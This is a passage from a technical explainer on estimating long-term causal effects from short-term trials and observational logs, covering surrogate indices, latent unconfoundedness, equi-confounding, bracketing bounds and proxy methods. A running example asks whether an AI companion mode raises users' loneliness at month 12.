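and a long-term effect of 0.021. This lies within the range of 0 to 0.032, but getting to a single number took another assumption. Under comparability, the relationship between S and Y is the same in the trial as in the logs, where users and non-users are mixed together.

Obradović shows that surrogacy and comparability jointly restrict who chooses the treatment, even though neither assumption is stated in terms of choice. In the companion example, they imply that users would have had a month-12 rate of about 0.32 without the mode, compared with 0.18 for non-users. Most of the raw difference in the logs would then come from differences between people who turn the mode on and people who don't. That could well be true, but an analyst who reports 0.021 is assuming it, because neither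 the trial nor the logs show it.

### Two ways surrogacy fails

The treatment may affect the long-term outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, derives the resulting error for a linear model. If δ is the part of the effect that bypasses the surrogate, the surrogate index converges to the true effect minus κδ, where κ is between 0 and 1. In Chen's main simulations κ is 0.994, so the index omits almost all of δ.

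The two-step method can show how much a bypass would matter for the companion mode. Suppose the links with and without the mode may differ by up to 0.05 at each level of early loneliness, which is half the difference in the logs between users and non-users who were equally lonely at week 4. Even if the links are monotone, the range of 0 to 0.032 widens to about −0.05 to 0.08, so the direction of the effect is again unknown.

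Surrogacy can also fail when nothing bypasses S, if a hidden cause affects both S and Y. Chen gives a compact example in which a hidden trait U is unrelated to treatment:

S = D + U and Y = S + U

The treatment raises S by 1 and thereby raises Y by 1. Among people with the same S, however, treated people have a lower U because the treatment supplied part of their S. Their average Y is therefore 1 lower than that of untreated people, so surrogacy fails. If half the people are treated and U has a variance of 1, a straight-line prediction of Y from S has a slope of 1.8. The effect estimated with the surrogate index would then be 1.8, while the true effect is 1.

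In the companion case, U could be a long-standing illness that makes people lonely both early and late. If the mode makes some healthy people lonely at week 4, a smaller share of the lonely people in the trial arm with the mode will be ill, and their prospects will be better than those of lonely people in the other arm. Treatment invariance fails here for the same reason. It requires more than the treatment working only through S, which is how it is sometimes summarised. García and colleagues' model also requires the remaining influences on Y to be unrelated to S, which excludes a hidden cause of this kind. Some researchers try to correct for the hidden cause by using extra measurements as proxies for it.

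### The surrogate paradox

If surrogacy fails, an estimate can have the wrong sign. Suppose a company runs a trial of reminders to open the companion, and they raise the share of people who chat daily at week 4 from 40% to 50%. In the logs, which predate the reminders, 20% of daily chatters have high loneliness at month 12, compared with 30% of everyone else. The surrogate index gives 0.10 × (0.20 − 0.30) = −0.01, a reduction of one percentage point in the share of people with high loneliness.

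Now suppose that daily chatters are less lonely only because sociable people chat more, and that the reminders take time away from friends. The month-12 loneliness rate might rise to 24% among daily chatters and 32% among the rest, which would raise the overall rate from 26% to 28%. The reminders would then make people lonelier even though they increase chatting and chatting is associated with less loneliness. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. In one of Chen's simulations, the true effect is 0.41 and the surrogate-index estimate is −0.09.

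The paradox occurs in the reminder example even though the links are monotone both with and without the reminders. Adding treatment invariance to monotonicity prevents it. For a yes-or-no short-term outcome, the two assumptions make the long-term effect equal to the short-term effect multiplied by a nonnegative number, which is why the companion range of 0 to 0.032 contains no protective effect. If the trial had found that the mode reduced loneliness at week 4, the same assumptions would have ruled out harm at month 12.

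### How often surrogate methods go wrong

Chen compares seven estimation methods on simulated experiments, mostly with 10,000 participants and up to 2,000 repetitions of each design. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which a 95% confidence interval contains the true effect, so it should be close to 95%. In the main comparison, the long-term outcome is already known for a random fifth of the participants. The surrogate index is fitted to data from that fifth in the first three rows of this table. In the last two rows, it is fitted to older data in which the surrogate was more weakly related to the outcome.

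| Simulated situation | Coverage of the surrogate index |
|---|---|
| Surrogacy holds | 95.6% |
| 20% of the effect bypasses the surrogate | 68.2% |
| 60% or more bypasses it | 0% |
| Slope was 0.5 in the old data and is now 0.7 | 30.9% |
| Slope was 0.5 in the old data and is now 0.9 | 0.3% |

When surrogacy holds, the index's typical error is about a third of the error from using only the participants with known long-term outcomes. But violations of surrogacy are hard to notice. Chen tests a diagnostic that compares the index with a more robust estimate. With 10,000 participants, if between 9% and 37% of the effect bypasses the surrogate, the intervals are unreliable but the diagnostic misses the problem in most datasets. With 100,000 participants, this range shifts to between 3% and 16%. A larger experiment can detect smaller violations, but its intervals are narrower, so smaller violations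 also make them unreliable.

Real experiments show the same problem. In a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, Chen hides most of the final outcomes and tries to recover the effect from early signals. The surrogate index is off by 24.9%, and its intervals contain the benchmark effect only 7.2% of the time, while the diagnostic detects the violation in 11% of the random splits. In an advertising experiment with almost 14 million users, the diagnostic does detect the violation.

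Chen recommends PPI++, which uses participants with known long-term outcomes to correct the predictions for everyone else. Its coverage stays between 95.0% and 95.7% however much of the effect bypasses the surrogate. Coverage is worse for rare outcomes, at 85.0% on a sample of 30,000 from the advertising experiment. The method can't be used in the companion trial as described, because nobody followed any participants to month 12, but following even a random tenth of them would make it usable.

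Liu and colleagues propose a related method that also needs some long-term outcomes from the trial. It starts from a robust estimate, which does not assume surrogacy, and switches to a surrogate-based one if that appears to have a smaller total error. They prove that in large samples the method does essentially no worse than the robust estimate. Chen is less optimistic about adaptive methods in general. A hybrid that gives more weight to the surrogate index when the diagnostic detects no problem still had a bias of 10.7% in the marketing experiment. The two results are compatible, since a method can have a small average error in large samples and still give misleading intervals in a sample of ordinary size.

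### Learning from past experiments

Companies that run many experiments can check whether early effects have predicted later ones. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) do this in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, using 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. If surrogacy and comparability hold and the relationships are linear, the same rule should predict both the control group's later outcomes and the later treatment effects. They reject this prediction (p = 0.000023). They also test whether one linear rule fits all the experiments by comparing each with its 50 closest matches. For about 77% of roughly 1,000 metrics, the matched experiments follow a significantly different rule from the rest, compared with about 5% expected if a single rule held. Both tests assume linear relationships, so curvature could account for some of the rejections.

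Hartog and colleagues' method treats each past experiment, rather than each user, as one observation. It selects the past experiments whose early effects most resemble those of the new one and uses them to predict the new experiment's later effect from its early effects. In the DoorDash application, it predicts the effect at day 55 from effects over the first 20 days. The method does not need surrogacy, because effects that bypass the early outcomes become part of the prediction if they recur across experiments. Hartog and colleagues report that it improves on surrogate methods that use the same averaged data. They could not compare it with the surrogate index, which requires records of individual users.

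In a similar approach from medicine, Stijven and Gilbert's *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2026) examines whether trials with larger effects on a surrogate index also have larger effects on the clinical outcome, and applies this to antibody levels in COVID-19 vaccine trials. The method treats the available trials as random draws from a population of possible trials, here all the late-stage COVID-19 vaccine trials that could have been run in 2020 and 2021. Stijven and Gilbert admit that this population is vague, and warn that a surrogate that works well within it may not work for a vaccine with a different mechanism or for a new variant of the virus.

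The same limit applies to the companion mode. To predict its effect at month 12, a company would need several earlier experiments, each followed for a year, on features that affect people in similar ways. Experiments on prices and page layouts would probably be a poor guide to the effects of a feature that people treat as a friend.

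## What follows from assumptions about who chooses to use the system?

Treatment invariance restricts how early loneliness leads to later loneliness and assumes nothing about why people turn on the companion mode. An analyst can instead make an assumption about people's choices and let the mode affect loneliness at month 12 by any route. The two main assumptions of this kind are latent unconfoundedness and equi-confounding. Either one reduces the range of −0.41 to 0.59 to a single number, but the two numbers are far apart.

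### Latent unconfoundedness

Athey and colleagues proposed latent unconfoundedness for their class-size data. In symbols, it is

D ⊥ Y(d) | S(d), X, for d = 0 and d = 1

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Among people with the same recorded traits and the same potential early outcome S(d), those who chose the treatment and those who declined it must have the same distribution of Y(d).

People who would have high loneliness at week 4 with the companion mode on make up 30% of the population, and two-thirds of them are users. Under latent unconfoundedness, the non-users in this group would have had the same month-12 rate with the mode on as the users did, 0.60. The assumption still allows for confounding, because the share of users who belong to this group can differ from the share of non-users who do. But all the unobserved confounding has to run through the short-term outcome, as Chen and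 Ritzwoller put it informally.

The calculation has two steps. For each level of early loneliness, the analyst takes the month-12 rate from people who chose the option in question. Then they average these rates, using the shares of lonely and less lonely people in the matching arm of the trial:

- with the mode: 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.32
- without the mode: 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.20

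The long-term effect is 0.12, two-thirds of the raw difference of 0.18.

The averaging step needs the trial because the logs show S(1) only for users, and users are not typical. Averaging over the logs' own shares would return the raw rates, 0.36 and 0.18. Athey and colleagues also describe the correction as a reweighting of the logs, which gives the same answer when outcomes are yes-or-no. Since 40% of users were lonely at week 4, but only 30% of the whole population would have been if everyone had the mode on, each lonely user counts as 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 of a person and each other user counts as 0.70/0.60 = 1.17.

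The assumption also gives separate effects for users and non-users. Without the mode, 30% of users would have been lonely at week 4, so their month-12 rate would have been 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.22. Their actual rate was 0.36, so the effect among users is 0.14. For non-users, the same steps give 0.28 with the mode and 0.18 without it, an effect of 0.10. That is a lot of harm for a group in which the mode would have made no difference on average at week 4.

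Latent unconfoundedness rules out any unrecorded trait that affects both use and later loneliness without affecting loneliness at week 4. Suppose some people know in January that they will move to a new city in the summer. They turn the mode on because they expect to need company, but in week 4 they still have their friends nearby. Suppose also that 25% of users and 5% of non-users are movers at every level of early loneliness, and that moving raises the chance of high loneliness at month 12 by 0.50. Moving then adds 0.125 to the users' rate and 0.025 to the non-users' rate, which accounts for the whole difference of 0.10 between users and non-users who were equally lonely at week 4. If the mode affected loneliness at month 12 only through early loneliness, its true effect would be 0.02, but the calculation would still give 0.12.

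### The conflict with treatment invariance

Under treatment invariance, the long-term effect lies between −0.006 and 0.032. The figure of 0.12 is outside that range, so the two assumptions cannot both hold in these data.

The two assumptions imply different causes for the 0.10 difference between equally lonely users and non-users. Under latent unconfoundedness, the mode causes it, and the estimate of 0.12 is this 0.10 plus 0.02 from scaling up the early effect. Under treatment invariance, the mode doesn't affect people's average prospects beyond what shows at week 4, so the 0.10 must come from differences between people who turn the mode on and people who don't.

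Athey and colleagues describe latent unconfoundedness as strictly weaker than the assumptions behind the usual surrogate estimators. This is correct if those assumptions rule out both hidden confounding beyond S and effects that bypass S, which is roughly how Chen and Ritzwoller summarise surrogacy. Treatment invariance alone does not restrict who chooses the mode, so it is neither weaker nor stronger than latent unconfoundedness. For someone worried about slow harm, latent unconfoundedness has the advantage of allowing for it, but it also attributes to the mode every later difference that week-4 loneliness doesn't explain, which could easily be too much.

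### Equi-confounding

Ghassami, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Experimental and Observational Data for Identification and Estimation*, propose an alternative: confounding biases the early and late comparisons by the same amount. For outcomes without the companion mode, this additive form of equi-confounding requires

E[Y(0) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0] = E[S(0) | D=1] − E[S(0) | D=0]

where E stands for an average, or a rate when the outcome is yes or no. A matching condition applies to outcomes with the mode.

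This assumption is the counterpart of parallel trends, the assumption behind difference-in-differences. For example, an economist comparing a state that raised its minimum wage with one that didn't might assume that, without the raise, employment would have changed by the same amount in both. In difference-in-differences, the early measurement comes before the treatment, so the treatment did not cause the initial difference between the groups. Here, the early measurement comes at week 4, when the companion mode has already had time to have an effect, so the analyst needs the trial to separate that effect from the confounding.

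Without the mode, 30% of users and 20% of non-users would have been lonely at week 4, a difference of 10 percentage points. Under equi-confounding, the difference without the mode would be the same at month 12. Since 18% of non-users were lonely at month 12, 28% of users would have been lonely without the mode. The observed rate among users was 36%, so the estimated effect on them is an increase of 8 percentage points.

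The users' rate without the mode is the 0.30 recovered earlier by subtraction, and Ghassami and colleagues prove a version of that step that also adjusts for recorded traits. They warn against using the control arm's rate of 0.25 instead. External validity makes the trial and the deployed population alike as a whole, but users are a self-selected part of that population. Using 0.25 would wrongly put the early confounding at 0.05 and the effect among users at 0.13.

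For outcomes with the mode, the early difference is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, so non-users would have had a month-12 rate of 0.36 − 0.20 = 0.16 with the mode on. Their actual rate was 0.18. The mode would therefore have protected them slightly:

| Assumption | Effect among users | Effect among non-users | Effect for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confounding in the logs | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Latent unconfoundedness | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
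| Equi-confounding | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.03 |

Equi-confounding and treatment invariance narrowly conflict, even though the overall effect of 0.03 falls inside the treatment-invariance range. Under equi-confounding, the month-12 loneliness rates for everyone are 0.26 with the mode and 0.23 without it. A single link from each early outcome to month-12 loneliness can produce both rates only if 8% of people who were not lonely at week 4 are lonely at month 12, but the logs imply a minimum of 8.6%.

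Equi-confounding depends on how researchers measure the outcomes, because it assumes that the bias is the same absolute amount at both times. Athey, Chetty and Imbens (2020), in *Using Experiments to Correct for Selection in Observational Studies*, reject a simple subtraction for their own data because third-grade and eighth-grade test scores may be on different scales. Even with the same loneliness questionnaire at both times, the cut-off matters. Suppose the company adopted a stricter definition of high loneliness at month 12, and this halved every month-12 rate in the logs. Equi-confounding would still subtract 0.10 for confounding, so the estimated effect among users would change from 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08 to 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01. The estimate under latent unconfoundedness would halve, from 0.14 to 0.07.

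### The bracketing theorem

A simple model shows why neither assumption implies the other:

Y(0) = α + ρS(0) + e

ρ measures how much early differences persist, and e contains all other influences. Latent unconfoundedness holds for Y(0) if e is unrelated to the choice of treatment among people with the same S(0). Equi-confounding holds if e is unrelated to that choice overall and ρ equals 1. We cannot tell from the data which assumption is true.

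Park and Sasaki (2024), in *A Bracketing Relationship for Long-Term Policy Evaluation*, prove that an analyst can nevertheless know which assumption gives the larger estimate of the effect among the treated. The theorem has two conditions, both about outcomes without treatment:

- **A non-explosive process.** Let Ψ(s) be the average change Y(0) − S(0) among untreated people in the logs whose early outcome was s. Ψ must not rise with s. People who start high must not, on average, pull further away from people who start low. In the simple model this means that ρ is at most 1.
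- **Stochastic dominance.** Untreated people in the logs must have early outcomes that are consistently higher than those in the trial's control arm, or consistently lower. "Consistently" means that, whatever threshold one picks, the same group has at least as many people above it.

Latent unconfoundedness gives the smaller estimate if the untreated people in the logs have higher early outcomes than the control arm, and the larger estimate if they have lower ones.

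Park and Sasaki emphasise that analysts can test stochastic dominance by comparing the two groups directly. The condition on Ψ also looks testable because the logs contain both outcomes for untreated people, although Park and Sasaki do not present it that way. With yes-or-no outcomes, both conditions always hold. The condition on Ψ holds because someone who starts at 1 can only stay there or fall, and someone who starts at 0 can only stay there or rise. Stochastic dominance holds because one of the two groups' rates is always at least as high as the other.

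In the companion example, Ψ(1) = 0.50 − 1 = −0.50 and Ψ(0) = 0.10 − 0 = 0.10, so Ψ falls as s rises. Among non-users, 20% had high loneliness at week 4, compared with 25% of the control arm. Non-users have the lower early outcomes, and latent unconfoundedness therefore gives the upper end of the bracket: 0.14, against 0.08 under equi-confounding. The proof rests on an identity that these numbers can illustrate:

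share of users × (upper estimate − lower estimate) = average Ψ among non-users − average Ψ in the control arm

The left side is 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03. On the right, the averages are 0.20 × (−0.50) + 0.80 × 0.10 = −0.02 and 0.25 × (−0.50) + 0.75 × 0.10 = −0.05, and their difference is also 0.03. The average for the control arm uses the early outcomes from the trial but the Ψ values from the logs, because nobody followed the control arm to month 12.

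The effect among users is 0.14 if latent unconfoundedness holds and 0.08 if equi-confounding holds. An analyst who believes that one of these assumptions is true, but doesn't know which, can report a range of 0.08 to 0.14 and conclude that the mode harms its users. Strictly, however, that belief allows only the two end points, because an effect of 0.11 would mean that both assumptions are false.

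The values in between make more sense as different views about how long confounding lasts. Without the mode, users would have had a rate 0.10 higher than non-users at week 4. The effect among users is 0.18 minus the part of that difference that remains at month 12. Under latent unconfoundedness, only 0.04 remains, because a difference in early loneliness predicts a later difference 40% as large, and the effect is 0.14. Under equi-confounding, the full 0.10 remains and the effect is 0.08. If many users were recently bereaved and are slowly recovering, a remaining difference between 0.04 and 0.10 is quite plausible, and so is an effect between 0.08 and 0.14.

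If both assumptions fail, the theorem gives no guarantee. In the example of people who plan to move, the difference without the mode grows from 0.10 at week 4 to 0.14 at month 12. The true effect among users is then 0.04, half the lower figure, even though both of the theorem's conditions still hold.

For researchers who want one number and expect the effect not to be negative, Park and Sasaki recommend latent unconfoundedness as the cautious choice. They reason that scientists usually regard a false discovery as worse than a missed one, and that latent unconfoundedness gives the smaller estimate in the direction Park and Sasaki consider typical. The advice does not carry over to the companion mode, where latent unconfoundedness gives the larger estimate, 0.14. Someone who wants to avoid overstating the harm would report the smaller estimate, 0.08. A safety team may consider missing a real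 harm the worse mistake, in which case 0.14 would be the cautious number.

### Small classes in Tennessee and New York

The class-size data allow these methods to be compared with a long-term experimental result, which is rarely possible. In third grade, small classes raised scores by 0.181 in the Project STAR trial but were associated with lower scores in New York, and the New York gap was larger in eighth grade. When Athey and colleagues adjust for gender, ethnicity and free school lunches, the trial's estimate falls to 0.157 and the New York differences shrink to −0.048 in third grade and −0.074 in eighth.

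They attribute the remaining third-grade discrepancy, 0.157 + 0.048 = 0.205, to how pupils end up in small classes in New York. To correct for this, they first compute a residual for each New York pupil, which is the pupil's third-grade score minus the score the trial results predict from the pupil's traits and class size. If schools put struggling pupils into small classes, those pupils will have low residuals. They then compare eighth-grade scores among pupils with the same residual.

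A residual one point higher is associated with an eighth-grade score 0.640 higher, so a third-grade bias of 0.205 should become a bias of about 0.205 × 0.640 = 0.13 by eighth grade. Adding this to the estimate of −0.074 turns an apparent harm into a modest benefit of roughly 0.06. The full regression gives 0.061, with a standard error of 0.018. Under equi-confounding, the full 0.205 would carry over and the benefit would be near 0.13.

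In the 2025 revision of their paper, Athey and colleagues report that the corrected test-score estimates replicate the experimental ones. They also estimate that reducing third-grade class sizes by 25% raises high-school graduation by 0.7 percentage points.

Athey and colleagues' 2020 analysis treats the trial as ending in third grade, but Park and Sasaki have eighth-grade scores for its participants. They set these scores aside, estimate the eighth-grade effect from the third-grade trial results and the school records, and then compare the estimates with the effect in the trial. This follows a test that the economist Robert LaLonde devised in 1986 for studies of job training. Park and Sasaki restrict it to pupils eligible for free lunches and estimate the effect among pupils in small classes:

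| Pupils | Raw difference in records | Latent unconfoundedness | Equi-confounding | Eighth-grade effect in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.163 | 0.186 | 0.479 | 0.181 |
| Black | −0.148 | 0.253 | 0.703 | 0.201 |
| Black boys | −0.130 | 0.281 | 0.835 | 0.193 |
| Black girls | −0.163 | 0.214 | 0.567 | 0.207 |

The trial figure of 0.181 in the first row is an eighth-grade effect among these poorer pupils. It matches the third-grade figure for all pupils only by coincidence. The estimates under latent unconfoundedness are much higher than Athey and colleagues' 0.061, but they cover a poorer group and measure a different quantity.

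The two estimates are in the opposite order from those in the companion example. New York pupils in regular classes had higher third-grade scores than the trial's control arm, so latent unconfoundedness gives the lower end.

Equi-confounding does badly here, with estimates about 2.6 to 4.3 times the trial's. Park and Sasaki reject equality between its estimates and the trial's in every row. For latent unconfoundedness, they cannot reject equality in any row, with p-values from 0.33 to 0.94.

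This is encouraging for latent unconfoundedness but not decisive. The trial estimate in the first row has a standard error of 0.044, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.27, and for Black boys the standard error is 0.085. The comparison could therefore miss a fairly large bias. The four rows are also not independent, because Black boys and girls appear in the two rows above them. In all four rows the trial's effect is slightly below the lower end of the bracket, although sampling error could explain that. The comparison also tests external validity between Tennessee and New York at the same time as the assumption about selection. Park and Sasaki accept that, for this reason, their results do not formally validate latent unconfoundedness or refute equi-confounding.

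They also calculate that the equi-confounding method would match the trial if a fraction of 0.58 of the early confounding persisted, whereas the method assumes that all of it does. Third-grade test scores evidently help predict how pupils will do in eighth grade, but early differences between pupils persist only in part.

### Do people choose in the way the assumptions require?

A good result for class sizes does not show that latent unconfoundedness is reasonable for an AI companion. Ghassami and colleagues think it may be too strong for many real settings. Their objection is that an unmeasured cause of both treatment and the long-term outcome generally violates it. The exceptions are special cases in which the short-term outcome reveals the hidden cause exactly, such as

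S = θD + γX + U

where U is the hidden cause, and θ and γ are fixed numbers. Anyone who knows S(d) and X can work out U, so comparing people with the same S(d) and X is as good as comparing people with the same U. If S also contains random noise, this no longer works. A week-4 loneliness score surely does contain noise, because someone can be chronically isolated and have had a nice weekend. A chronically lonely person and a usually cheerful one may then have the same score, with very different prospects for month 12.

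Athey and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that the hidden confounder cannot have more dimensions than the short-term outcome. A single yes-or-no score is unlikely to account for bereavement, illness and shyness, each of which could affect both use and later loneliness in its own way. Taking more measurements at week 4 would help, as long as they capture what drives people's choices.

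Park and Sasaki reach a similar conclusion from the opposite direction. They consider a broad class of selection rules that let people act on a lasting trait and on early circumstances, but not on later shocks, which they cannot foresee. Under some technical conditions, latent unconfoundedness holds for every rule in this class if and only if S(0) reveals the lasting trait. This seems a demanding requirement when S(0) is a single test score. To support it, they cite earlier work by Chetty and colleagues, in which adjusting for pupils' past scores gave unbiased forecasts of teachers' effects on achievement. Other work with the Project STAR data found that past scores were excellent controls for predicting adult earnings.

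That defence is fairly persuasive for schools, where officials may place pupils partly based on the same scores that researchers later use. It doesn't carry over to a loneliness questionnaire, because people decide to turn on a companion mode based on private knowledge about their own lives, and the company's survey may capture only a little of it.

Standard economic models of self-selection make the problem more concrete. Ashenfelter and Card's 1985 model of job training has people enrol if

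S(0) + βY(0) ≤ c

where S(0) and Y(0) are their early and late earnings without training, c is a threshold, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight they place on the future. If β is 0, early earnings alone determine enrolment and latent unconfoundedness holds. If β is positive, then among people with the same early earnings, those with worse later prospects are more likely to enrol, and the assumption generally fails. The people in the companion example who turn the mode on because they plan to move are forward-looking in just this way.

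In this model, equi-confounding requires people to ignore the future when they choose whether to use the system, and it also requires that the average change from S(0) to Y(0) not depend on S(0). The second condition is hard to believe given the companion logs. Among non-users, the rate of high loneliness fell by 0.50 for those who were lonely at week 4 and rose by 0.10 for the rest.

Equi-confounding is more plausible than latent unconfoundedness under A. D. Roy's 1951 model, in which people compare how they would fare with and without the treatment. Latent unconfoundedness generally fails even if they look only at the short term, because their choice depends on S(1), which may be related to Y(0) among people with the same S(0). For instance, someone who knows that chatting with software cheers them up may also tend to recover quickly without it. Equi-confounding can still hold if each person's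 outcome without the treatment is the sum of a fixed personal level, a change over time common to everyone, and noise unrelated to the gains from treatment.

A persistent trait can therefore violate latent unconfoundedness without violating equi-confounding. A long-standing illness that raises the risk of loneliness by the same amount at week 4 and month 12 cancels out under equi-confounding. Under latent unconfoundedness, the analyst removes its influence only to the extent that the week-4 score reflects it. If the illness gets worse during the year, or if the patient's visitors gradually stop coming, equi-confounding fails as well.

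Ghassami and colleagues concede that their assumptions are not logically weaker, but consider them more plausible in practice. The class-size results suggest the opposite, at least for test scores. Neither shows which assumptions hold for loneliness, so an analyst with only the companion data would do well to report both figures, along with the assumptions about users that each requires. An analyst who only partly trusts latent unconfoundedness can also assume it fails by a stated amount and recalculate the effect. Park and Sasaki mention another approach to persistent confounding, but it requires several short-term outcomes in sequence, and the companion trial recorded only one.

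## Which extra measurements can stand in for an unmeasured confounder?

Latent unconfoundedness fails for the companion mode if the week-4 loneliness score is only a noisy measure of whatever leads people to turn the mode on. A noisy measure can still be enough if researchers know how noisy it is. Statisticians call it a proxy, meaning a variable that reflects a hidden trait but does not itself affect some part of the causal chain. The loneliness score is a proxy for social isolation if, among equally isolated people, it predicts neither who uses the mode nor who is lonely at month 12.

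### Recovering the missing averages

Suppose the companion trial also included a long interview at week 4, which shows whether each participant is isolated, meaning that they have nobody to confide in. The logs still contain only the loneliness score. In both arms of the trial, the two measures are related like this:

| | Isolated | Not isolated |
|---|---|---|
| High loneliness score | 0.9 | 0.1 |
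| Lower score | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Suppose also that isolation accounts for all the confounding. The analyst can then work out what share of the users in the logs are isolated, even though nobody interviewed them. If that share is w, the rate of high loneliness among all logged users at week 4 must be 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w). The observed rate is 0.40, so w = 0.375.

The month-12 rates take one more step. Among users, 24% were lonely at both week 4 and month 12 (0.40 × 0.60), and 12% were lonely only at month 12 (0.60 × 0.20). Write u for the share of users who are isolated and lonely at month 12, and v for the share who are not isolated but lonely at month 12. Then

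0.9u + 0.1v = 0.24

0.1u + 0.9v = 0.12

which gives u = 0.255 and v = 0.105. The month-12 rate is therefore 0.255/0.375 = 0.68 among isolated users and 0.105/0.625 = 0.168 among the rest. The trial shows how many people would be isolated if everyone had the mode, and the analyst averages the two rates with those shares. The same steps for non-users complete the table:

| | With the mode | Without the mode |
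|---|---|---|
| Isolated share in the logs (users or non-users) | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Month-12 rate, isolated | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Month-12 rate, not isolated | 0.168 | 0.089 |
| Isolated share in the trial arm | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Month-12 rate for everyone | 0.296 | 0.226 |

The long-term effect is 0.07. (The lower rate among isolated people with the mode doesn't mean that it helps them, because the mode also changes who is isolated by week 4.)

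Using the score as an ordinary control gives 0.12, the estimate under latent unconfoundedness. But 84% of users with a high score are isolated, compared with 56% of the non-users who would have a high score with the mode on. Users and non-users with the same score therefore still differ in isolation, and the estimate wrongly attributes the effects of that difference to the mode.

### When the proxy is too weak

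To solve these equations, the analyst divides by the determinant of the matrix, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An error of 0.01 in the users' week-4 rate would therefore change their estimated isolated share by only 0.0125. If the score were high for 32% of isolated people and 28% of the others, the analyst would divide by 0.04, and the same error would change the share by 0.25. If the two percentages were equal, the matrix would be singular and infinitely many answers would fit.

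The completeness condition rules out the singular case by requiring the proxy to vary enough with the hidden trait that only one set of averages fits the data. When both take finitely many values, the columns of the matrix must be linearly independent, so the proxy must take at least as many values as the trait. A matrix can satisfy this condition and still be so close to singular that estimates are useless in samples of ordinary size.

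Kawato shows how large the errors can get in a simulation with a three-level trait and a true effect of 3.30. With 1,000 people in each source, direct inversion has an average error of −15.7. Tikhonov regularisation, which adds a small penalty to discourage extreme solutions, reduces the average error to −0.42. With 8,000 people in each source, the penalised estimate is essentially unbiased and its 95% intervals contain the true effect 92.8% of the time. An estimate that treats the coarse measure as the trait itself is off by about 1.55 at every sample size, and with 2,000 people or more its intervals never contain the true effect.

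The penalty doesn't always make the method work well. In a second simulation, where the trait varies continuously, coverage is 78.8% with 1,000 people per source and only 89.6% with 8,000.

### What the trial should measure

The interview example follows Kawato's design, which starts from the logs that already exist and asks what a new trial should add. There are three rules:

1. Collect the same coarse measure as the logs, and score it in the same way.
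2. Add a detailed measure of the trait behind people's choices. It must remove the confounding, and once it is known, the coarse measure must say nothing more about who uses the system or about their average long-term outcome.
3. Distinguish no more levels of the trait than the coarse measure can separate.

The last two rules conflict. Removing the confounding requires detail, but a yes-or-no loneliness score can distinguish only two levels of a confounder. If the company stored the full questionnaire score instead of only whether it passed a cut-off, the logs could support a finer measure.

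Kawato tries the design on data for 9,084 people from the evaluation of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. The evaluators offered places at random. In each of 1,000 repetitions, Kawato draws a "trial" sample and an "observational" sample of 4,500 people each. The detailed measure, present only in the trial sample, is weekly earnings in year 3. The coarse measure, present in both samples, is the share of weeks worked that year. Each measure is sorted into three categories. The long-term outcome is weekly earnings in year 4, and the effect to recover is $19.50.

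To create confounding, Kawato draws the observational sample so that the chance of treatment depends on the earnings category a person would have with the offer. This table gives the average error and, in brackets, the coverage of 95% intervals:

| Chance of treatment | Proxy method | Correction using the coarse measure alone | Regression on the observational sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with earnings | −$4.09 (92.9%) | $6.37 (77.0%) | $27.32 (0.5%) |
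| Falls with earnings | $3.33 (92.4%) | −$8.21 (69.4%) | −$28.76 (0.2%) |
| Lowest for the middle category | −$5.21 (93.6%) | $8.45 (66.3%) | $10.74 (51.1%) |

The middle column is Athey and colleagues' selection correction with weeks worked in place of the trait. The proxy method's main advantage is much better interval coverage. It also has less bias, but its estimates are more scattered. In the first and third rows, its typical error, counting both bias and scatter, is slightly larger than the simpler correction's ($9.97 against $8.81, and $10.57 against $10.17).

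The test also favours the proxy method, because Kawato made selection depend only on earnings category, which guarantees that the assumption about people's choices holds. Another assumption fails, because people in the same earnings category who worked different shares of the year go on to earn different amounts in year 4. The difference is about $9 on average, compared with $136 between neighbouring categories, but this small failure accounts for more than half of the proxy method's bias. Kawato could detect it only because Job Corps recorded both the detailed measure and the long-term outcome for the same people. In a real application, the two would come from different people, so nobody could check this assumption.

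### Using a series of short-term outcomes

When a hidden trait U can't be measured well even in a trial, repeated short-term outcomes can serve as the proxies instead. *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (Imbens, Kallus and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to address persistent confounding, in which U affects the treatment, the early outcomes and the late outcome.

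One method divides the early outcomes into three successive groups, S₁, S₂ and S₃. Its key assumption is that, among people with the same S₂, hidden trait and recorded traits, S₁ is unrelated to S₃ and Y. For the companion mode, the three groups could be loneliness at weeks 1, 2 and 4. Loneliness at week 1 could then affect the outcomes at week 4 and month 12 only through loneliness at week 2. The hidden trait and the mode may still affect each of these outcomes directly.

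The method looks for a bridge function h, a score calculated from recorded variables that has the same average as Y at every level of the hidden trait:

E[Y | S₂, D, U, X] = E[h(S₃, S₂, D, X) | S₂, D, U, X]

Nobody can solve this directly, because U is hidden. Imbens and colleagues prove that, under completeness, S₁ can replace U in the equation. Suppose that the companion logs had all three weeks, and take the users who were lonely at week 2. Of those who had also been lonely at week 1, 62% were lonely at week 4 and 51.2% at month 12. Of those who had not, the figures were 32% and 33.2%. If h is x for people lonely at week 4 and z for the others, then

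0.62x + 0.38z = 0.512

0.32x + 0.68z = 0.332

so x = 0.74 and z = 0.14. These two scores reproduce the month-12 rate in both week-1 groups, which contain different mixes of isolated and other people. If completeness holds, they also reproduce it within each level of isolation, so they remain correct in the trial, where the mix is different again. The analyst finds scores like these for each option and each week-2 result, applies them to the trial participants and compares the two arms.

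A second kind of bridge function reweights the people in the logs so that they resemble the people in the trial. Combining the two kinds gives an estimate that is correct if either bridge function is correct.

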